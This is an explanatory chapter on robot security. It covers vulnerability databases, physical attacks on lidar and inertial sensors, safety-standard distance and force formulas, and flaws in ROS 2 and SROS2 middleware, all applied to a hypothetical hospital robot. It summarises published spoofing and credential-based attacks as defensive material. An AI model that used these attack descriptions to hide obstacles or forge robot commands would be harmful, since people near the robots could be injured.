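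These figures group flaws by the attacker's route, so they do not show how many flaws are in each layer. A flaw reachable over a network may be in a message service (L2), a model server (L3) or a customer-account system (L4). The very small number of flaws that require physical access is also weak evidence that L1 is secure. Deceiving a lidar with a laser, for example, exploits the way the sensor works, and researchers usually publish such an attack as an experiment on a type of sensor rather than record it as a flaw in a particular product.

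The earlier Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD) comes from Alias Robotics, a robot-security company. The company's *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* describes it as a community-contributed list of vulnerabilities and weaknesses, with a 90-day deadline for disclosing new vulnerabilities. Most software flaws already receive a number in the public CVE list, but its entries contain little more than a short description and references. In a forum thread with the same title, a supporter of the project says RVD should add each flaw's impact, a severity score suited to robots, and advice on mitigation. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, showed 227 open issues in RVD's repository in August 2024. This count is not comparable with the newer database's 255 robot records, because an open issue may be only a weakness and a closed one may still describe a real flaw.

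### Why the counts mislead

Both databases reflect where people have looked for flaws. One company, Alias, runs RVD, issues CVE numbers and finds many of the flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020), an RVD record whose number Alias assigned, describes mobile robots from the manufacturer MiR whose internal ROS network was open to poorly secured Wi-Fi. Alias is also the credited finder in GCVE's *CVE-2020-10274* (2020), which describes how an attacker on the robot's network could copy stored data such as indoor maps. This isn't improper, but a manufacturer may have many entries simply because Alias examined it. The newer database has a similar tie to the security firm VicOne, whose researchers organize the group's Robotic Hacking Village, according to the group's description on CTFtime, a calendar of hacking contests.

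A single project can shift the totals. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) lists 38 findings, 16 of them critical, from just three consumer robots. Those 38 findings equal 15% of all the robot records in the new database. The researchers assigned the severity scores themselves, and some of the findings lack a working demonstration.

Tools also miss some kinds of flaw more than others. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) describes a system that the security company Forescout built around Claude models. The system examined ten pieces of networking software used in industrial, medical and other devices. It confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them new, after about 10 hours of automated analysis and 80 of validation. But it rediscovered only 33 of 82 known flaws, doing best with memory errors and worse with mistakes of logic or design. As such tools spread, the databases will probably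 fill with the flaws that the tools find easily, and the totals will rise even if robots are no less secure.

Counts also depend on the rules for inclusion. In a press release for DEF CON 34, VicOne counted "more than 20" public security incidents and disclosures involving AI-driven machines in 18 months, while the database it helped to build has over a thousand records.

The number of flaws also does not measure harm. TechRadar's *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* reports that the manufacturer Unitronics had only two relevant security advisories, yet attackers compromised at least 75 of its industrial controllers within about three months through default or missing passwords. Advantech had the most critical vulnerabilities, but none of them appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws.

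For robots, a single entry can cover very different dangers. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that a security failure across a whole fleet of toy robots exposed 13 million conversations. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* reports that every Yarbo robotic mower had the same administrator password. The mowers weigh over 200 pounds and have blades, so even a smaller fleet of them could do far more bodily harm than the toys.

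Exposure is a better guide than a count, though harder to measure. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018) searched the public internet for robots whose ROS master responded to requests from anyone. The ROS master is the program that lets a robot's other programs find one another, and outsiders who can reach it may be able to read the robot's sensors and move its actuators. The researchers confirmed this by taking over one robot with its owner's consent. They also found two of their own machines, a Baxter robot and a drone, which nobody had meant to put online.

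### A hazard with no vulnerable part

Suppose the hospital's robots stop wherever they are when they lose contact with the dispatcher. A small fire in a utility room knocks out the Wi-Fi on the fourth floor. One robot stops, as specified, in a doorway between two fire compartments. The robot holds the fire door half open, so smoke gets through, and the porters cannot get the beds past.

An engineer checking this robot against the table row by row would find nothing wrong. Its sensors detected the doorway correctly, its motors followed the right program, and nobody forged or altered a message. The engineer would consider the lost connection under denial of service, but would probably list the outcome as "robot stops" and treat it as harmless. Neither database would have an entry for the case, because none of the products involved is defective.

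Examining components one at a time is therefore not enough, as Feng and colleagues argue. Hazard analyses such as STPA start from the harm and work back to the commands that could cause it, so they are more likely to find the doorway problem. An engineer can catch some of these cases in a threat model by also asking, for each row, where in the hospital and at what moment a correct message would do harm.

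## What can fail at the sensors, actuators and onboard hardware?

The robot's software senses and acts on the corridor only through the sensors and actuators of the physical layer (L1). Each sensor derives its reading from a physical signal, such as an echo or the movement of a tiny weight, so anything else that produces the same signal produces the same reading. Glare, fog, drift and wear cause false readings, and attackers cause them deliberately with light, sound or counterfeit radio signals.

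### How the sensors measure

A lidar calculates each distance from the delay *t* between a laser pulse and its echo:

*d* = *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light. A bed ten metres away returns the pulse after 67 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and an error of one nanosecond shifts the bed by 15 centimetres. A basic lidar accepts any pulse of the right wavelength that arrives while its receiver is open. Fog droplets reflect some of the light early, so points appear in empty air. A polished elevator door deflects the pulse, and the scan may then show open floor where the door is. An attacker's laser can likewise add points where nothing stands, or swamp the real echoes so that a person disappears from the scan. Cameras have a similar weakness, since low sun or a lamp reflected in a wet floor can wash out part of the image.

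An inertial sensor contains microscopic weights on springs. Acceleration or rotation displaces them, and the software adds up the readings to estimate speed and position, so small errors accumulate. A constant error *b* in measured acceleration causes a position error of ½*bt*² after a time *t*. If *b* is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the error is half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute. Temperature and age cause such drift. Sound can cause larger errors if its pitch makes the weights resonate. Feng and colleagues cite research in which attackers used this effect to disturb a drone's balance.

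A satellite receiver calculates its position from the travel times of radio signals from at least four satellites. Buildings block or reflect these signals. The signals are also weak and lack robust authentication, so a receiver can lock on to a stronger counterfeit. A 2022 survey of sensor attacks, also titled *SoK*, rates satellite spoofing as more mature than the other kinds. The hospital robot works indoors and doesn't use satellite positioning. In a self-driving car, a false position can also distort accurate lidar data. The car moves during each lidar sweep, so its software uses the estimated motion to correct the points. According to Feng and colleagues, spoofing can corrupt this correction and make the car miss or misplace objects.

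### Lidar attacks, from the laboratory to the road

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tried to make Baidu's Apollo driving software detect a nonexistent obstacle about five metres ahead of a car. They used the Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning lidar that most researchers used at the time. Repeating earlier attacks failed because the false points covered only 8 degrees of the view and Apollo's neural network did not detect them as an obstacle. They then searched for arrangements of points that the network would detect as one. Their method succeeded about 75% of the time, but it assumed full access to Apollo's model. They showed the effects on driving only in Apollo's simulator, where one car braked hard and another remained stopped at a traffic light.

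Newer lidars have features meant to keep neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other. Timing randomization varies when each pulse is sent, and pulse fingerprinting gives pulses a pattern that the receiver checks when they return. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine lidars, old and new, and three types of object detector. They could draw a shape of their choice, such as a false car, only on the ageing VLP-16, so a central assumption of the earlier work held for just one of the nine lidars. But hiding real objects takes less precision. A new attack removed more than 5,000 points from a 10-by-10-metre area, enough to hide five cars, and timing randomization did not prevent it.

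In 2025 Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, reported roadside attacks on a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h, starting from 110 metres away. No earlier physical test had involved a target moving faster than 5 km/h. The attacks hid objects with a success rate of at least 96% until the vehicle was 20 metres away, which they give as its braking distance. A car that first detects an obstacle at that distance will hit it, because it travels another 5 metres during a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. In a separate trial, a car running the Autoware.ai driving software crashed into a mock parked car.

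Pulse fingerprinting had largely resisted the 2023 attack, so the team developed a new attack for lidars with that feature. It removed at least 96% of the points within the attacked angle, and on the moving vehicle it succeeded every time down to 40 metres. If the object reappears at that distance, the car still has room to stop, so fingerprinting may be worth having even though it can be defeated. The trials assumed a straight, flat road and a known lidar height. They showed that the attack is possible at road speed, but did not measure how often it would work in ordinary traffic.

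An attacker can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. Many robots locate themselves by matching each scan to a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, for three popular matching methods. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to places with many distinctive features, including indoor spaces, where earlier versions often failed.

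*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how mirrors can deceive a car's lidar. Mirrors are cheap and would be less conspicuous in a hospital corridor than a laser rig, and every hospital already has polished steel, which can act as a mirror. The tests covered one family of spinning lidars at low speed in clear, dry weather, which is closer to conditions in a hospital than on a motorway.

### Better sensors and second opinions

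Software cannot easily repair a scan after such an attack. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that jamming leaves points which are nearly random and look statistically the same as real ones. Some engineers therefore try to authenticate the light inside the sensor. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a prototype chip that marks its pulses by both strength and timing. The chip measures distances up to 120 metres and protects 73% of the points during an attack. Strengthening authentication by doubling the number of pulses also doubles the laser power, which may harm people's eyes, as Sato and colleagues point out in their road study. Another type of lidar, which emits a continuous beam of varying frequency (FMCW), is naturally more robust but expensive.

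Engineers can also compare sensors that work on different principles. If the camera images suggest that the robot has lurched sideways but the inertial sensor registers no acceleration, one of them is wrong. Nagata and colleagues use inertial data to detect a false lidar position and limit the resulting error. Because inertial estimates drift, this check works only over short periods and catches sudden jumps in position more easily than gradual shifts.

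A robot needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. Suppose its lidar and camera each miss one person in a thousand, and each detect someone in one empty corridor out of a hundred. If the robot stops whenever either sensor detects someone, it misses only one person in a million, but it stops needlessly in about two empty corridors out of a hundred. If it stops only when both detect someone, needless stops fall to one in 10,000 empty corridors, but it misses about two people in a thousand. The cautious rule suits a slow robot, although it also makes the robot easier to halt with a false obstacle. The combined rates assume that the sensors fail independently, but steam from a laundry room could blind both at once.

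### Motors, power and firmware

A robot can move unsafely even when its plan is correct if the motor controller doesn't carry out its commands. Suppose the control software commands 0.8 metres per second, but a controller with altered firmware drives the wheels at 1.6 and reports 0.8. With its usual reaction time and braking, the robot now needs 1.76 metres to stop instead of 0.56. If the controller is the planner's only source of speed data, the planner can't detect the error and won't slow the robot to correct it. A speed estimate from the lidar would reveal the difference. Feng and colleagues note that an attacker who controls the motor drive may also be able to disable the drive's speed and current limits.

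Wear and heat can produce similar faults without an attacker. A worn joint has play in it, poor lubrication can make a motor oscillate, and if a joint lock releases under load, the arm drops what it is carrying. In the gripper, interference between neighbouring pressure sensors can give a false reading, so the robot may crush an object it should hold gently. Unstable power can corrupt a calculation, and a disturbed clock can cause a camera image to be paired with a lidar scan from a different moment. Unusual vibration, temperature or power use can give early warning of such faults, but does not show whether the cause is wear or tampering.

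Firmware is the software stored in a device to run its hardware. If a device does not check its firmware, a malicious version survives every restart. Secure boot prevents this by starting with a small program that nobody can alter, which verifies the signature on the next program before starting it. Each program then verifies the next, up to the core of the operating system. Feng and colleagues point out that a VLA's weights usually load after this chain ends, so they need a separate check. Secure boot also cannot show that a signed program is free of bugs or that the chip itself is genuine.

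Sensors contain their own computers, which secure boot on the main computer does not cover. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) examines malware inside a lidar that an attacker can activate from a distance. The malware stays in the sensor, whereas external laser attacks require careful aim and end when the laser stops. The robot's maker therefore has to ask whether the lidar's supplier also verifies the lidar's firmware.

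### Stopping without the main computer

Some wrong commands will get past these checks, so the robot needs a way to stop that does not rely on the computer that issued them. In a common design, the emergency button opens a separate circuit, which cuts the power to the motors. Springs then clamp the brakes, which electric current had been holding open. A frozen or hijacked main computer cannot prevent this. A person triggers an emergency stop, whereas a scanner, bumper or speed monitor triggers a protective stop automatically. For a smoother stop, many machines brake under power before the circuit cuts it. An attacker may be able to block a stop command sent by radio or through software, so Feng and colleagues want designers to protect the whole chain from button to brake.

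Independent safety circuits can also enforce limits while the robot is moving. A new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in 2025. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared it with the 2011 edition in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The new edition sets out safety functions that monitor speed, check that a stopped robot stays still, and limit stopping time and distance. It also introduces requirements to protect the settings of these functions, including checksums that reveal changes.

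For most robots, the required reliability is "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure of the function per million hours. That is more than a century of continuous operation for one robot, but a fleet of 1,000 could have one such failure about every six weeks and still meet the limit. A failure can cause harm only if the function is needed at that moment. Small robots, with moving parts of up to 10 kilograms, forces of up to 50 newtons and speeds of up to 250 millimetres per second, need only the lower level b. These levels do not measure the likelihood of an attack, for which the new edition requires an assessment of cyber threats, which the old one did not mention.

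### How much distance does a person need?

A robot can avoid hurting people by stopping before they can reach it, a method called speed and separation monitoring. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gave a formula for the necessary distance in 2016. Hartmann and colleagues confirm that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 takes up most of the specification's requirements and makes the formula binding. For a robot that brakes at a constant rate, *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) writes it as

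*S* = *h*(*t* + *v*/*a*) + *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *C*.

Here *h* is the person's speed towards the robot, *v* the robot's speed towards the person, *t* the robot's reaction time and *a* its braking deceleration. The first term is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes, and the next two add up to the robot's stopping distance. *C* is a margin for measurement error. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the specification's fuller version, which has separate terms for the uncertainty of each position and for how far a hand can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it.

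If the robot does not measure the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. The table applies the formula to the hospital robot, leaving out *C*.

| Case | Person moves | Robot moves while reacting | Robot moves while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s, reaction 0.3 s, braking 1 m/s² | 2.08 m | 0.30 m | 0.50 m | 2.88 m |
| Reaction 0.1 s slower | 2.24 m | 0.40 m | 0.50 m | 3.14 m |
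| Half the speed | 1.28 m | 0.15 m | 0.13 m | 1.56 m |
| Half the braking, on a wet floor | 3.68 m | 0.30 m | 1.00 m | 4.98 m |

This robot's stopping distance, as given in the first section, is 0.8 metres, which is enough if the person stands still. If the person is walking towards it, the robot needs 2.88 metres. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres, because the two approach each other at 2.6 metres per second. The half-second lidar delay that led to the hypothetical collision with the nurse would have added 1.3 metres.

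The same formula gives the highest permitted speed at a given distance from a person. This robot may move at 0.68 metres per second when the person is 2 metres away and at 0.26 metres per second at 1 metre, but it must stand still within 0.48 metres. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) applies a simpler rule to factory arms, in which speed increases linearly from zero at an inner boundary to full speed at an outer one. If the speeds at both boundaries satisfy the formula, so does the speed at every point between them, because the curve of permitted speeds never falls below the straight line there.

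Faster sensing and braking allow people and robots to work closer together. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a separation of only 0.236 metres for an arm that moves at 5 metres per second, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100 milliseconds. This excludes allowances for uncertainty in the person's position and for reach into the sensing field. The calculation uses a braking distance of 50 millimetres, but an arm that braked evenly over 100 milliseconds would travel 250 millimetres. That would raise the total to 0.436 metres, so it is safer to measure the stopping distance than to assume it.

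The method also depends on detecting the person. A light curtain stops the robot whenever anyone crosses it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that continuous tracking instead lets a robot keep working with someone about 0.2 metres away. But if an attack or a smear on the lens removes that person from the scan, the formula permits full speed.

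### How hard may a robot touch someone?

Where people and robots have to touch, designers limit the force and pressure of contact. ISO/TS 15066 lists limits for 29 regions of the body and distinguishes collisions that let the body part recoil from those that trap it, for example against a wall. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 keeps these limits in an annex that is formally only informative, although the main text refers to them and requires integrators (the companies that install robots) to measure contact forces.

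Feng and colleagues attribute the empirical basis for such limits to collision research by Haddadin and colleagues. The pressure values, however, come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The values are therefore thresholds of pain rather than injury. Hospital patients may have fragile skin, fresh wounds or no feeling in a foot, so a limit derived from healthy volunteers may not protect them.

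A simple model shows how a force limit becomes a speed limit. If the body part acts as a spring of stiffness *k*, the peak force in a collision at speed *v* is

*F* = *v*√(*μk*), with *μ* = *mM*/(*m* + *M*),

where *m* and *M* are the moving masses of the person and the robot. Take a chest with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, a mass of 40 kilograms behind it and a force limit of 280 newtons. A 120-kilogram robot could then hit it at no more than 0.32 metres per second. In the imaginary collision with the nurse, at nearly 0.6, a blow to the chest would have reached about 520 newtons. A light arm with a moving mass of 5 kilograms could go up to 0.84.

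Pressure also depends on the contact area, so designers round edges and add padding. The tool matters too, since an arm that is harmless when carrying a bag of linen can injure someone when holding scissors. The 2025 edition therefore replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application".

### When stopping is dangerous

These protections mostly work by stopping the machine, which is usually right for an arm bolted to the floor but may be wrong for a vehicle in traffic. Cao and colleagues simulated two effects on driving, and both were unwanted stops. One could cause a rear-end collision, and the other could block an intersection.

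A humanoid robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so it falls if an emergency stop cuts the power. If the robot is treated as a rigid rod of height *L* pivoting at its feet, its head hits the floor at a speed of √(3*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. For a robot 1.3 metres tall, that is about 6 metres per second, much faster than the contact speeds calculated above. A real robot would crumple and fall differently, but anyone beside it would still be in danger.

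ISO 10218 does not specify what such machines should do instead. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it excludes medical robots, service robots that deal with the public and consumer products, among others. The new edition defines mobile platforms but excludes their mobility from its scope. The standard therefore does not cover the hospital robot, though the formula and force limits are still useful engineering guidance for it. In 2025, ISO's robotics committee began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance.

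A conventional stop circuit is reliable because it is simple and needs no map, camera or learned model. But a car that has to pull over, or a humanoid that has to crouch before its motors switch off, needs working sensors, power and computation for several more seconds. Its designers therefore have to protect a second, smaller control system from whatever might disable the main one.

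## What can fail in the robot's operating system and middleware?

An order to brake is useful only if it reaches the motors in time. In the hospital robot, it passes through the middleware layer (L2), which carries nearly all the messages that the robot's programs exchange. These programs generally accept any message with the right topic and format, even if it is false, late or sent by the wrong program.

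### How a velocity reaches the wheels

ROS 2 divides a robot's software into nodes, each of which does one job. The hospital robot might have nodes for the lidar, obstacle detection, route planning, velocity control and the wheels. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains how the middleware connects them. When the wheel node starts, it announces that it subscribes to messages of a certain type on the topic "desired velocity". The control node announces that it publishes such messages. If the topic names and message types match, the middleware links the two nodes, a process called discovery. In the first version of ROS, discovery relied on a single program, the ROS master, so the whole robot depended on it. In ROS 2, DDS lets nodes find each other directly. Since 2025, ROS 2 has also fully supported Zenoh, an alternative to DDS designed for unreliable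 wireless links.

Once linked, the control node publishes perhaps 20 velocity commands a second, in the same way whether the wheel node runs on the same computer or over a Wi-Fi connection. A developer can therefore move the planner to a remote server without rewriting it. But Lee and colleagues point out that this convenience hides changes in the network, which can delay a command.

### Well-formed messages can be wrong

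A robot's wheel node might receive the same command, "0.8 metres per second, straight ahead", three times. The first time, the planner used a scan that missed a linen trolley. The second time, the command was right when the control node sent it, but then waited in a queue for half a second. The third time, the command came from a test program that a technician forgot to close. The middleware checks that the velocity field contains a number, but not whether that speed suits the corridor.

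Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022) observe in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* that ROS 2 messages do not include information about their publisher, so the wheel node cannot identify the sender of a velocity command from the message alone. The basic velocity message, Twist, also has no time stamp, although a stamped version exists. ROS 2 allows several publishers on one topic. This lets a technician take over with a joystick, but if the planner is still running, the wheels may jerk between the two commanded speeds.

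### What ROS 2 can check

ROS 2 has security functions that guard against messages from the wrong sender, but they are off by default, which leaves messages between nodes unencrypted. The robot's owner can turn them on with SROS2, a set of tools for managing the security features of DDS. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) describes three mechanisms.

- **Authentication** establishes who is taking part. Each participant has a private key and a certificate, which a certificate authority has signed. The robot's owner usually acts as this authority.
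- **Access control** limits what each participant may do. A signed permission file could allow the control node to publish velocities and allow a display only to read them.
- **Encryption** keeps outsiders from reading messages or replaying old ones. The method, AES-GCM, also lets the receiver detect any alteration.

SROS2 stores the keys and permissions in enclaves, which one or more programs can use. DDS applies the permissions to participants, and nodes that run in the same process normally share one participant. If a developer runs the display and the control node in one process to save computing time, the display also gets permission to publish velocities.

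Many developers leave ROS 2's security features off. Engineers at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas found much of the ROS 2 tooling difficult to use with security enabled. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that teams often go without security because of the work involved in configuring it and managing certificates.

### Four flaws in SROS2

Deng and colleagues examined whether SROS2 enforces its own rules. They built a simplified model of ROS 2 from its source code and derived six requirements from the published ROS 2 threat model. A model checker, a program that searches the model for states that violate a requirement, found the four flaws listed below. The researchers tested the first three in simulated fleets. For all four, they assumed that an attacker already controls one robot in the fleet.

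| Flaw | Where the protection failed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Old permissions remain valid | SROS2 issued new permission files without cancelling the old ones | In an airport, a cleaning robot kept control of doors outside its area and blocked other robots |
| Permissions update late | DDS read a participant's permissions only when the participant started | On a campus, the fleet controller accepted false positions and sent another robot into obstacles |
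| Traffic reveals the network | The default setting signed messages but did not hide who was communicating | In a clinic, an eavesdropper could infer which robot was patrolling, guiding visitors or delivering |
| Permission files reveal too much | Official sample files listed the rights of other nodes | Any robot could read parts of the others' security settings |

The researchers also tested the first three flaws on three small TurtleBots in a model warehouse. When the fleet controller received false positions, a robot crashed into walls and other robots if its obstacle avoidance was off. With obstacle avoidance on, the robot stopped because the avoidance software's commands conflicted with the controller's. The same failure in L2 therefore led to a collision or a blocked aisle, depending on whether obstacle avoidance in L3 was on.

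The maintainers of ROS 2 acknowledged the flaws but only partly addressed them at the time. Deng and colleagues write in their abstract that the maintainers had implemented the suggested mitigation in the latest version of SROS2, but in the body of the paper they report that the maintainers had added instructions to the testing version for cancelling certificates by hand, and that a complete automatic solution did not yet exist. Deng and colleagues argue that the first two flaws cannot be fully patched, because an owner cannot constantly monitor every robot over an unstable network.

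Other reports of flaws in ROS 2 vary in quality. In *83 bogus CVEs assigned to Robot Operating System (ROS)*, Esler (2024) objected that 83 entries in the public CVE list gave no specifics or evidence. Three of them cited a paper whose more technical part was based on a beginner's tutorial. The problems described in Canonical's *Security vulnerabilities on the Data Distribution Service (DDS)* are better documented. One came from the DDS standard itself and could let an attacker use DDS software to flood a network with traffic, so several suppliers had to issue updates or advice.

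### When a trusted program sends false data

As the surgical-robot example showed, a valid signature proves only that the sender has the key. Sakib, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, tested this on a small self-driving vehicle that ran SROS2. Without credentials, a computer on the same network could not see any protected topics, but with stolen credentials it could join as a legitimate participant. False commands made the vehicle brake on a clear path or accelerate until it crashed, and false detections made it drive past a stop sign. Sakib and colleagues recommend that receiving nodes also check whether values are physically plausible.

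The attacker may not need to steal a key. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) showed on a robot arm that malicious software on the robot could send false reports through a network secured with SROS2, and they disclosed the problem to the ROS 2 team. They also found that, of 74.7 million downloads of ready-made ROS containers (packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run), about 10% were of containers from outside the main verified sources. Those containers are not necessarily malicious, but a robot's maker may know little about who built them.

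An operating system should keep such software away from other programs. On an ordinary Linux computer, however, programs that run under the same user account can often read each other's files, including keys. In *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* (2025), Xia, Gao and Shi found ways to break the isolation between parties that share one ROS 2 system. A stricter operating system could help, such as one built on seL4, a small kernel with a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. seL4's *Securing ROS* reports that basic ROS nodes can run on the kernel, but lists camera support among the work still to do.

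Ordinary access rules also do not control what a node does with data after reading them. The hospital robot's obstacle detector needs the camera images, and it might publish a small preview for technicians. A logging node without access to the camera could then read the preview and upload pictures of patients to the cloud. Information-flow control attaches a label, such as "patient image", to the data and to anything a node computes from them. Only nodes with clearance for that label can receive the results. *Decentralized Information-Flow Control for ROS2* (Pandya, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of this kind called Picaros.

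Later surveys have taken up the idea. A 2025 survey of humanoid robots, also titled *SoK*, recommends labelling topics to keep unlabelled nodes from leaking data. Feng and colleagues call access rules for individual topics necessary but insufficient. They point to research on cryptographically binding each node to a declared list of topics and checking the list at startup. This would stop the display from publishing velocities, but it would not reveal a false distance from the lidar node, because that node is allowed to publish distances.

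### Robots on the open internet

These protections don't help a robot if its owner leaves them off and connects it to the internet. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* reports three scans between December 2017 and January 2018, which found an average of 123 exposed systems, about 70% at research institutions. Chen, Der and colleagues (2024) repeated the scans in autumn 2023 for *Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles* and found an average of 194. Cleaning robots, absent from the earlier results, made up 57 of these and account for most of the increase. The share at research institutions had fallen to about 35%.

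Only 61 systems appeared in all three of the newer scans, while 240 appeared in just one. A single scan therefore misses many systems, although some of the 240 may be robots counted again at a new address. About one system in six was running a simulator, so an intruder who reached it probably could not have moved a real machine. Both studies looked for the master program of ROS 1. ROS 2 has no such program, so their counts do not show how many ROS 2 robots are exposed. The counts also miss robots that anyone on a hospital's internal network can reach but outsiders cannot.

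Chen and colleagues also set up decoy ROS systems around the world and recorded who contacted them. They found scanners looking specifically for ROS but no sign that any were malicious. The decoys exchanged only short test messages, so they may not have interested an attacker who wanted to move a robot.

The problem predates these scans and extends beyond ROS. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta et al., 2017) showed that an attacker who compromised the controller of an ABB industrial arm over the network could alter the arm's movements enough to spoil the product. The attacker could also show the operator false information about the robot's state.

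### Late messages

If the hospital robot moves at 1 metre per second and acts on a command that is 200 milliseconds old, it has travelled 0.2 metres since the control node sent the command. The command is based on an even older lidar scan. If the scan data took 50 milliseconds to arrive and the planner needed another 100, the robot is 0.35 metres past the point where it scanned the corridor. If the robot is also turning at half a radian per second, it rotates by about 6 degrees in 200 milliseconds, which shifts the apparent position of a person five metres away by half a metre.

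**Missed deadlines.** To send 20 commands a second, the control software must finish each one within 50 milliseconds. A developer can set a deadline for a topic in ROS 2, but Lee and colleagues explain that the middleware only signals a missed deadline and does not make the message arrive. The receiving node needs its own rule for what to do next, or a wheel node, for example, may keep the last speed it received. If the planner freezes for two seconds while the robot is moving at 0.8 metres per second, the robot travels 1.6 metres without guidance. A watchdog, a timer that stops the wheels after 200 milliseconds without a new command, would reduce this to 0.16 metres plus the braking distance.

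A real-time operating system can give the control node priority over less urgent work, such as uploading records, but the developer has to set the priorities correctly. Functions within one process may also have to run one at a time, so a slow map update can delay the function that handles a stop command. The robot's operating system also can't speed up a congested Wi-Fi channel.

**Overload and stale data.** Suppose a scan arrives every 50 milliseconds, but the busy computer takes 60 milliseconds to process each one. If the middleware queues every scan, the delay grows by 10 milliseconds per scan and reaches a full second after about six seconds. If the queue holds ten scans and drops the oldest when full, each result is based on a scan more than half a second old. Keeping only the newest scan works better for avoiding people, because fresh data matter more than complete data for that task.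 The node then skips one scan in six, but no result is based on a scan more than 110 milliseconds old.

The same choice arises when a message is lost. DDS can resend it, which is right for a command to unlock the medicine drawer. But a resent velocity command may arrive after the corridor has changed, and it uses bandwidth that newer commands need. Lee and colleagues describe this as a general conflict in wireless systems, where storing and resending data competes with urgent messages.

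Feng and colleagues cite research in which small delays in perception, planning or control caused deviations without triggering any fail-safe mechanism. Each program was still running and each message was correctly formatted, so a monitor that checked only for crashes would not have detected the problem.

**Clock drift.** A node can reject old data by comparing the timestamp with its own clock, but this works only if the clocks agree. Ordinary quartz clocks can drift apart by 50 parts per million, which is 180 milliseconds after an hour. Suppose the lidar's clock is ahead by that amount and the planner rejects scans more than 100 milliseconds old. A scan that is 200 milliseconds old appears to be 20 milliseconds old, and the planner accepts it. If the lidar's clock is behind, the planner rejects good scans and the robot stops for no visible reason. The robot's computers therefore have to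 synchronize their clocks regularly. The watchdog on the wheels avoids the problem because it measures the time since the last message with a single clock.

### The time that security takes

Encryption and authentication add processing to every message, and researchers have measured this overhead since the early days of ROS 2. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) compared the DDS security functions with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts a whole connection. A VPN can protect the link between the robot and a server, but it does not control which programs on the robot may publish velocities.

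Deng and colleagues tested SROS2 on two TurtleBots, using messages of up to 4,096 bytes sent 10 to 100 times a second, and found that it did not significantly increase processor load. Their own fix for the flaws encrypts each message for a chosen set of receivers, which also check the sender's key. It added about 4 milliseconds per message and raised processor use from 42.5% to 62.9% during navigation, and from 45.2% to 72.3% during exploration.

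They argue that the delay hardly matters, because robot fleets that depend on the cloud already tolerate network delays of seconds. That is reasonable for assigning deliveries but not for all control. At about 4 milliseconds per link, a message that crosses four links would be delayed by about 16 milliseconds. The hospital robot, travelling at 1 metre per second, moves 1.6 centimetres in that time, which is tolerable. A humanoid that adjusts its joints 1,000 times a second has only one millisecond for each cycle, so even one 4-millisecond delay would be too long.

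These measurements are averages over ten one-minute runs, but safety depends on the slowest message. Suppose 999 messages out of 1,000 take 5 milliseconds and one takes 200. The average is 5.2 milliseconds, but at 50 messages a second, a 200-millisecond delay occurs about every 20 seconds. The average delay would add 1.4 centimetres to the separation distance calculated in the previous section, and the longest would add 52 centimetres. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels is also 225 times as large as the largest message in the benchmark, so the robot's maker would have to measure the delay with real camera data and a fully loaded processor.

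For a slow indoor robot, an average delay of a few milliseconds is a poor reason to leave security off. Failed security checks are a bigger problem. If the control node's certificate expires during a delivery, the wheel node has to reject its commands, and the robot stops wherever it is, perhaps in a fire doorway. Updating permissions can also interrupt control. Deng and colleagues say that one simple remedy for late permission updates is to make every participant leave the network and rejoin. A hospital could renew certificates and update permissions while the robot is charging, but it may need to withdraw a compromised robot's access sooner.

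Feng and colleagues recommend lightweight authentication, predictable scheduling and separating safety-critical processes from others. The hospital robot's maker could encrypt only camera images and patient data, and sign velocities without encrypting them, since anyone in the corridor can see how fast the robot is moving. Signing alone might let an eavesdropper see which nodes are communicating, so the hospital would have to decide whether the time saved by not encrypting is worth that loss of privacy.

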